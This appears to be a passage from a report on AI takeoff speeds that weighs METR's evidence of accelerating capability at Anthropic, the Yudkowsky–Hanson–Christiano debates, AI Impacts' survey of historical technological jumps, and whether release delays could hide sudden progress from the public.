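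Gains of this size would make the capability curve about 10–13% steeper if better methods supply half of its slope. On OpenAI's own version of the ECI, the company's best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the best models from any developer have improved by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, but the two rates are not directly comparable because OpenAI's models score higher on the company's own version of the index. These figures show no sign of the doubling that METR found at Anthropic.

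Anthropic might have better internal models or use them more effectively. But the contrast with OpenAI is some evidence that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from something other than AI's help with research.

### A single rise or a self-sustaining loop?

One possible cause of the steeper curve is the heavy use of reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments, nostalgebraist (2024) responded to METR's findings by comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's records. The slope of the best ECI scores roughly doubled in 2024, mainly because of OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's models showed no such change then. Anthropic's slope roughly doubled in late 2025, even in the public data, and this could be a delayed version of OpenAI's doubling.

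This explanation fits the timing well, and few people credit AI agents with the 2024 acceleration, because agents were much weaker then. It also fits METR's view that other causes were important in late 2025. METR claims that AI has since become the main cause. Most of the evidence for that claim is hidden, but this explanation does not rule it out, because a company could get a boost from reinforcement learning first and then keep up the faster pace with AI's help.

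Even if AI caused the whole acceleration, a doubled slope would not show that the loop is self-sustaining. If AI speeds researchers up by a fixed factor, the curve steepens at first, but the slope gradually falls back towards its old value as the easier discoveries run out. The slope stays doubled only if AI's contribution keeps growing, and in a self-sustaining loop the slope itself keeps rising.

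So far, METR's analysis compares one slope before October 2025 with one slope after it, which can show that the rate rose but not whether it is still rising. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next 12 months, although it was not confident in this conclusion. Cotra points out that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. But a single change of slope cannot show that the acceleration is compounding, and the public evidence fits a single rise in the rate at least as well as it fits compounding.

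Scores from the next six months could help answer this question. The table below extends Anthropic's trend to April 2027 under three assumptions. The last row assumes the slope doubles every year, so to average 29 points a year over the past year, it would have risen from about 20 to 40 points a year.

| Slope from October 2026 | Gain in six months |
|---|---|
| Returns to the old rate | 8 points |
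| Stays at the new rate | 14 or 15 points |
| Doubles every year | 24 points |

METR's interval for the new rate corresponds to gains of about 11 to 21 points, so a gain of 24 would be hard to explain with a constant slope. A weaker feedback loop would take longer to detect. Researchers would also need to check that compute and staff had not started growing faster, since rising investment could also steepen the slope. The index would also have to remain a reliable measure, and METR's November review of public models is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

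Other companies' results would help identify the cause. If AI's help with research is responsible, OpenAI and Google should also speed up as their internal models reach a similar level. If Anthropic was mostly catching up or benefiting from a new training method, its progress should slow to roughly its competitors' pace once those gains run out.

The clearest evidence would come from an experiment inside an AI company. For several months, managers could limit randomly chosen research teams to last year's AI tools, without changing any team's staff or compute. They could then compare how many of each group's improvements still worked in large training runs. This would measure AI's effect on research without relying on lines of code or employees' estimates of their own productivity. Repeating the experiment with each new generation of models would show whether that effect was growing fast enough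 to keep the curve bending upwards.

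## Do past breakthroughs and human evolution give reason to expect a sudden jump?

AI's record is too short to show what happens when machines take over research, so people on both sides of the argument have turned to longer histories, mainly of other technologies and the human brain. They often use the same examples. Nuclear weapons, for instance, look like a sudden jump when measured by the energy in a bomb, but much less like one when measured by the damage that bombs did.

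### Does every doubling buy the same gain?

A general argument against a jump is that capability tends to rise by about the same amount each time resources double. Chess programs fit this pattern, and so have Go programs ever since programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses moves by playing out many games at random. Each generation of computer chips takes about twice as much computing power to design as the last. The large advances in rocketry, from the first liquid-fuelled rocket to the V-2, Sputnik and the Moon landings, each took many times more energy and labour than the one before.

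Nuclear weapons seem to break the pattern in energy density, with about a million times as much energy per kilogram as chemical explosives, but their effects in 1945 were less abrupt. The firebombing of Tokyo on 10 March killed over 100,000 people, which is within the range of estimates for Hiroshima (90,000 to 166,000) and above those for Nagasaki (60,000 to 80,000). Building the first bombs took 130,000 workers and $2 billion, and the United States still could not quickly make many more.

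Human evolution is the hardest case for the argument against a sudden jump. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over five or six million years, which is fewer than two doublings. Yet our ancestors went from almost no symbolic thought to language and mathematics. The argument's defenders reply that the chimpanzee brain was already very advanced at vision, movement and social life, but lacked one ability, and that filling this gap brought an enormous gain that cannot happen twice. They see no such gap in AI, because researchers have worked on every promising ability. Rival developers also copy whatever works, which other species could not do with human language.

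The weakness of this argument is that "the same gain" could mean the same number of points or the same percentage, and a constant percentage gain is compatible with an explosion. If AI does all the research and r is above 1, progress accelerates even though each doubling of research still produces the same percentage gain.

New methods can also break the pattern. In the 1990s, some of the best Go programs got no stronger on faster computers because they relied on hand-written knowledge. The steady gains began only after a breakthrough. In 1977, people expected factoring one 129-digit number to take quadrillions of years, but mathematicians found much faster methods, and volunteers factored it in 1994.

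One could dismiss any breakthrough by choosing a larger project to which it contributes little. The reply that factoring is only a small part of any larger project has this problem. It relies on the fact that if a step takes up 5% of the work, doing it instantly saves only 5%.

Critics have also asked what evidence could refute the argument. Its defenders answer that a long run of ever-shorter doubling times would, because they expect growth no faster than exponential wherever a system's output is used to improve the system. The single change of slope that METR found at Anthropic does not meet that test.

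### What human evolution suggests about returns

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed that each side write down the return-on-investment curve it believes in and state which historical observations would rule it out. He thought that extending past growth without understanding its cause could be badly misleading, and used the first nuclear reactor to illustrate the question.

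In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago stacked uranium and graphite until each neutron led, on average, to slightly more than one new neutron. Physicists call this average k. While k was below 1, the neutron count rose each time the team pulled a control rod out a little further, then levelled off. Once k reached 1.0006, the count kept doubling every two minutes until they shut the reactor down 28 minutes later. Fermi knew the count would keep rising because he understood the mechanism, but someone who had only a chart of the earlier readings would have expected another plateau.

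For AI, k is how much further improvement each unit of improvement pays for. It plays the same part as the product of r and the pass-through, which must be above 1 for the loop to sustain itself. Yudkowsky describes three possibilities:

- If k is well below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. Suppose an AI spends 1,000 units of effort and gets back only the natural logarithm of that amount, or 6.908 units. Reinvesting those units raises the return to just 6.915.
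- If k is about 1, AI grows exponentially, much as the world economy has.
- If k is well above 1, and the AI can reinvest its gains quickly, there is an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky uses human evolution to argue against the fizzle. Natural selection worked in much the same way throughout human evolution, so if intelligence had become much harder to improve, each step should have taken far longer than the last. But it took about 3.2 million years to get from early *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and only another 1.8 million to get to modern humans. Yudkowsky admits that he could have picked other fossils, but he thinks brain size over time also follows a straight line or bends slightly upward.

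Yudkowsky bases his argument about rising returns on the brain's energy use. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and natural selection tends to favor using energy where it most helps an animal reproduce. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with 19%. If more thinking were of little use, brains would shrink and the body would use the saved energy elsewhere. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of chimpanzees'. Yudkowsky infers that better "algorithms" in the brain made a larger brain more worthwhile.

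There is also a limit to how small the benefit of each mutation could have become. If a mutation raises its carrier's fitness by a fraction s, it has about a 2s chance of spreading to the whole population, and this takes about 2·ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size. With a population of 500,000, the figures are:

| Fitness advantage | Chance of spreading | Generations needed |
|---|---|---|
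| 3% | 6% | 875 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 8,750 |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | 87,500 |

Only a few hundred thousand generations separate us from our common ancestor with chimpanzees. If the typical advantage of a beneficial mutation had fallen to 0.03%, there would have been time for only a handful of improvements that each depended on the one before.

Human evolution is good evidence against the claim that each step in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. It is much weaker evidence about how large the returns were. Selection for intelligence probably became stronger as our ancestors came to depend on it, so brains could have grown faster even if improving them didn't get any easier. Yudkowsky accepts that we therefore can't firmly conclude that returns were increasing.

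### Was human intelligence a one-time gain?

Even if returns were high, they may have come from a threshold that humans have already crossed. Humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and can pass on what they learn through language. A person who grew up without either advantage would not build a nuclear reactor. If most of the difference in achievement comes from accumulated knowledge, a smarter AI would not repeat the leap from chimpanzee to human.

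Yudkowsky finds this argument fairly plausible for language but doubts that humans have already crossed every important threshold. Unlike people, AI systems can copy themselves, and they might one day transfer whole skills directly or rewrite their own code. But the first step can matter more than all later ones. For example, a civilisation might gain more by going from sharing none of what each person knows to sharing 1% than by going from 1% to 99%.

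AI Impacts also objects that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and only incidentally for skills such as mathematics. A skill can appear suddenly when nobody is trying to produce it. AI developers are trying to produce these skills, so they should build many systems that have human-like abilities but are somewhat worse than people.

Developers released a long series of language models that could write and reason a little before they released any that could do both well. The compute used to train notable models has also grown about fourfold a year, and a human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Training compute and brain size are very different quantities, but if a fourfold increase in hardware were enough for a leap like the one from chimpanzee to human intelligence, we should have seen one nearly every year.

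Human evolution was also a slow process. Brain size rose gradually over a few million years, though that is a short time compared with the history of life. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that many of Yudkowsky's early arguments for a jump support fast, continuous progress equally well. This is true of the argument from brain growth, because high returns make acceleration more likely but don't imply that one system will suddenly far surpass all earlier ones.

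### Many small pieces, or one large one?

In 2008, Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about whether AI would advance gradually. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries. Each invention would make others possible, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways.

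If progress consists of many small pieces, no single discovery can produce a large jump. With 1,000 equally valuable pieces, a company that secretly finds one is 0.1% ahead. The work on training efficiency suggests the pieces are much less equal. Two changes, one of them the switch from LSTMs to transformers, may account for most of the gain from better training methods between 2012 and 2023. But those gains grew with scale, so they arrived over several years as developers trained larger models. Hanson was probably wrong about the sizes of the pieces, at least for this part of AI, but largely right that progress would be gradual.

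Gradual progress can still be very fast. As Yudkowsky notes, Hanson himself predicted that an economy run by machines would double every one to twelve months.

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined a *slow takeoff* as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years requires about 19% growth a year, while the world economy now grows about 3% a year. Even a slow takeoff would be faster than any growth in history. A hyperbolic curve whose successive doublings take eight, four, two and one years would also count as slow.

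In his essay, Christiano expected relatively weak AI to transform the world before anyone built powerful AI, and he described slow takeoff as the view on which progress is faster. In a written exchange about the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky called this description disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI to have large effects later than he does.

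Both descriptions can be correct because they count from different dates. Take two invented forecasts:

| Forecast | AI transforms the economy | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | 2032 | 2040 |
| Fast takeoff | 2029 | 2030 |

In the slow forecast, the transformation comes eight years before superintelligence, compared with one year in the fast forecast. But the transformation itself happens three years later in the slow forecast than in the fast one. So the date when powerful AI arrives isn't, by itself, evidence for or against a jump.

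They also disagreed about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. In a later conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said he thought Yudkowsky was overestimating how large a jump it was. He asked Yudkowsky to predict whether the switch to neural networks would stand out on a chart of chess engines over time. Questions like this are useful because people can check the answers. Christiano was also uncertain of his own view, and gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one-third.

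A continuous model can also produce a faster timetable. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Capabilities rise continuously in this model, but many institutions would struggle to respond in four years.

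### A survey of past technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers expanded until 2020, examined how often large jumps occur in technology. In the researchers' example of their method, the best result five years ago was 600 units, progress had been running at 2 units a year, and a new invention now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would normally have taken 100 years but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

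The researchers recorded jumps of at least 10 years and called those of at least 100 years large. They also judged whether each jump was *robust*, meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and found 88 jumps of at least 10 years, most of which were not robust. Ten events caused robust jumps of more than a century:

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
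|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, First World War | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
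| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, looked for features these events had in common. Some depended on reaching a threshold in something other than the measured quantity. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but they could not compete with ships until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping, and by then they were about four times as fast. If the Wright brothers' first aircraft had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds.

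Missiles are an even clearer case. A missile travels unpowered for most of its flight, so to cross the Atlantic it must start at roughly 7,000 knots. Any missile that could make the crossing would break the speed record by a large margin. Grace points out that someone who followed both the range and the speed of rockets could have predicted this jump.

Other jumps reflected what people were willing to pay for. Germany sacrificed accuracy and payload for range in the Paris Gun because it wanted to frighten Parisians. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. Nuclear weapons combined a newly discovered source of energy with the Manhattan Project, which cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

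Jumps were also much more common in individual features of products, such as a ship's size, than in measures of overall usefulness. Product features averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else. The first Atlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would still have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Similarly, AI Impacts found no clear jump in the cost-effectiveness of explosives when nuclear weapons arrived, which supports the earlier argument that the bombs' effects were less abrupt than their physics.

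A jump in one feature of an AI system, such as its score on one mathematics benchmark, may be as real as the jump in message speed and still have little effect on how much useful work the system can do.

### How far can the survey guide expectations about AI?

AI Impacts found at least one large robust jump in 12 of the 38 trends it studied, or 32%. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the researchers collected around ninety suggestions of possible cases. Because they chose trends that they thought might contain jumps, the 32% is better read as a rough upper limit than as an estimate for technology in general.

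In the survey, the average trend had a 0.1% chance of a large robust jump in any given year, or about 1% per decade, but such jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in these trends. The 14% figure is more relevant to someone who assumes that AI will eventually reach a certain level and wants to know whether it will get there in a jump. Both figures are probably too high for a typical technology because they come from the same selected trends.

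How far ahead of its time the *Great Eastern* was depends on which earlier trend it is compared with. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the size of British warships had been following something close to a hyperbola, which headed towards infinity in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Nobody built a larger ship for about 40 years, so the *Great Eastern* is an example of both a jump and an explosive trend that stopped.

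In the discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one commenter doubts that such patterns mean much, because people can choose the period and measure that suit their story. Commenters also disagree about why nuclear weapons were such a sudden advance. The physics of a chain reaction may explain it, but the work of producing enough uranium and plutonium also mattered. If producing the material caused most of the delay, a watchful outsider could have anticipated the bomb.

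The survey's two AI trends, chess ratings and error rates in the ImageNet image-recognition contest, had no jump of ten years or more. AlexNet, the neural network that won the contest in 2012 and led many researchers to adopt deep learning, was only a few years ahead of the trend. But the ImageNet trend had only two years of earlier data, and two cases are too few to show that AI progress is unusually smooth.

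Jumps often come with changes in the rate of progress. Of the 15 trends whose rate changed sharply, 14 had at least one such change that coincided with a jump. After the new superconductor, for example, the record temperature rose 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, even if the jump itself was small.

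### How large was the jump to Claude Mythos Preview?

Claude Mythos Preview is a good test because its score on Anthropic's version of the ECI surprised many people. Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and Mythos Preview on 7 April. Their scores, read off Anthropic's chart, are about 153 and 161, a gain of 8 points in two months.

At the earlier rate of 15.5 points a year, 8 points would take 8/15.5 years, or just over six months. AI Impacts' method subtracts the two months that actually passed, so the discontinuity is about four months.

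Anthropic also fitted a line that bends at Opus 4.6, where its slope rises from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, a 4.28-fold increase. Over two months, the new slope gives a gain of about 11 points, which would take 8.6 months at the old rate. This differs from the 8-point gain on the chart, perhaps because the readings are imprecise or because the fitted line passes below Opus 4.6's score.

A third possibility is that the trend had already become steeper. Anthropic's data are also consistent with a bend at Opus 4.5, followed by a slope of 28.8 points a year, almost the same as the slope METR later found using newer models.

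| Earlier trend | Size of Mythos Preview's jump |
|---|---|
| 15.5 points a year, using scores from the chart | About 4 months |
| 15.7 points a year, using the line that bends at Opus 4.6 | 6 to 7 months |
| 28.8 points a year since Opus 4.5 | Just over 1 month |

None of these is close to the survey's ten-year minimum. The jump to Mythos Preview was probably also smaller than the jump to o1-mini, an early reasoning model that was roughly ten months ahead of its trend on the public ECI. If Anthropic used much more compute for Mythos Preview than for earlier models, the jump would be even smaller on a chart with compute on the horizontal axis.

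But ten years is an unhelpful minimum for a technology that is moving this fast. The next table converts jumps of different lengths into ECI points and time horizons, assuming 15 points a year and a time horizon that doubles every four months:

| Size of jump | ECI points above trend | Time horizon compared with trend |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5 | 2 times |
| 1 year | 15 | 8 times |
| 5 years | 75 | About 33,000 times |
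| 10 years | 150 | About 1 billion times |

A five-year jump in AI would move a system from tasks that take a person an hour to tasks that take more than 15 years of full-time work, but AI Impacts' survey would not have counted it. So the rarity of hundred-year jumps in other technologies doesn't show that a dangerous jump in AI is unlikely. A better comparison would measure jumps by their effects or by how many doublings they contain, but the survey's headline figures don't.

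Progress after Mythos Preview partly fits Grace's pattern. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was back on the old trend. But Anthropic's later models improved faster than those before October 2025, and a jump at Mythos followed by a steeper slope fits the data well. If that description is right, the change in slope matters more for forecasts than the jump. The jump is a one-time gain of four months, while the steeper slope adds an extra 10 points a year, or 30 points after three years.

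### Could a missing component cause a larger jump?

One version of the argument from human evolution still deserves attention. An AI system might be far better than people at most parts of a job but lack one ability that the job requires. Adding that ability would suddenly make all the system's other abilities useful.

AI's abilities are uneven. OpenAI's agents monitor training runs well but struggle to plan experiments and judge research. This makes the argument more plausible now than when the best systems each did only one thing.

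AI Impacts illustrates the idea with self-driving cars. By the time a car is safe enough to drive everywhere, it may be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when such cars become common. But companies rarely have to replace a person all at once. They can give a machine the tasks it does well and leave the rest to people, which spreads the gain over a longer period. The same should be true of AI research, where agents already do parts of the work.

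The size of the jump depends on whether a partial version of the missing ability is useful. A half-finished word processor is of little use to a writer, so progress on one could go unnoticed until it works. The missing abilities in research seem less all-or-nothing. OpenAI's agents succeed about a quarter of the time at their weakest type of work, so there is room for gradual improvement.

Two past breakthroughs in AI had modest effects at first and larger ones over the following years. Reasoning put o1-mini less than a year ahead, and transformers were only about seven times as efficient as LSTMs at small scale. A future component could be more important than either, but nobody has identified one that would have no effect until it was complete.

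Some people suspect that intelligence depends on a single simple idea. If so, finding it could cause a jump, though AI Impacts notes that people have discovered many simple things without causing one. Current neural networks may already use the idea and mostly need more compute and refinement, in which case the jump has already happened or will never come.

### Is there a threshold at full automation?

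The transatlantic flight suggests another way for smooth trends to produce a jump. AI might get gradually better at research for years without replacing researchers, then become good enough to work without them.

Yudkowsky expected that a mind trying to improve itself would either get stuck or take off, with only a narrow range in between. AI has been helping with research at Anthropic and OpenAI for some time, and the improvement does not yet appear to sustain itself. This suggests that the range is fairly wide when people and AI work together. It doesn't test his claim directly, because he was describing a mind that improves without outside help.

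The reactor also shows why a threshold may give some warning. Below k = 1, each neutron still leads to others, so the total settles at 1/(1 − k) times what it would be without a chain reaction. The law of motion for research gives the same formula. If people add to research input at a constant rate and AI adds more as it improves, the growth of efficiency eventually settles at 1/(1 − k) times its rate without AI's help. Here k is r multiplied by the pass-through:

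| k | Long-run growth compared with no help from AI |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | Growth keeps accelerating |

If k rises slowly, progress should become several times faster, a change people can measure, well before the loop can sustain itself.

How much warning this gives depends on how quickly k rises. Growth takes time to settle at its new rate, so if k went from 0.5 to above 1 in a few months, there might be little sign of it beforehand. That could happen if a single new system automated most of the tasks that researchers still do themselves. If companies automate those tasks one by one, k should rise more gradually. Even a rapid rise would only change how fast the curve bends, without causing a break in it, because the automated researchers would still have to find improvements and train better systems.

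### Could the public see a jump that developers did not?

Copying an advanced AI system can spread the effects of a jump that has already happened, but doesn't create one. Once a company has built one such system, it can run many copies, which might seem to take the amount of machine intelligence from almost nothing to an enormous quantity in days. AI Impacts replies that all software can be copied this way, and that a new program usually replaces one that was only slightly worse and just as widespread.

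The gap between finishing a model and releasing it can create a jump that only outsiders see. If a company always releases its models eight months after finishing them, the public curve is the same as the internal one, eight months late. If the company then releases its newest model immediately, the public sees eight months of extra progress at once. If internal progress is steady, the jump can't be larger than the progress the company makes in the length of time it cuts from the delay.

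The jump outsiders see can be larger if progress inside the company has sped up, as in the earlier case of a developer that released nothing for eight months while AI did its research. Even the rates measured at Anthropic would be enough to cause this. If a company's progress rose from 15 to 29 points a year and it released nothing for the first year, its next model would be 14 points above what outsiders expected, or about 11 months ahead of the public trend.

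Delays can also hide a jump. Anthropic published the scores for Mythos Preview but did not make the model generally available. The next new model most customers got was Opus 4.7, which was on the old trend. Someone who judged progress only by the models they could use would not have noticed the jump.
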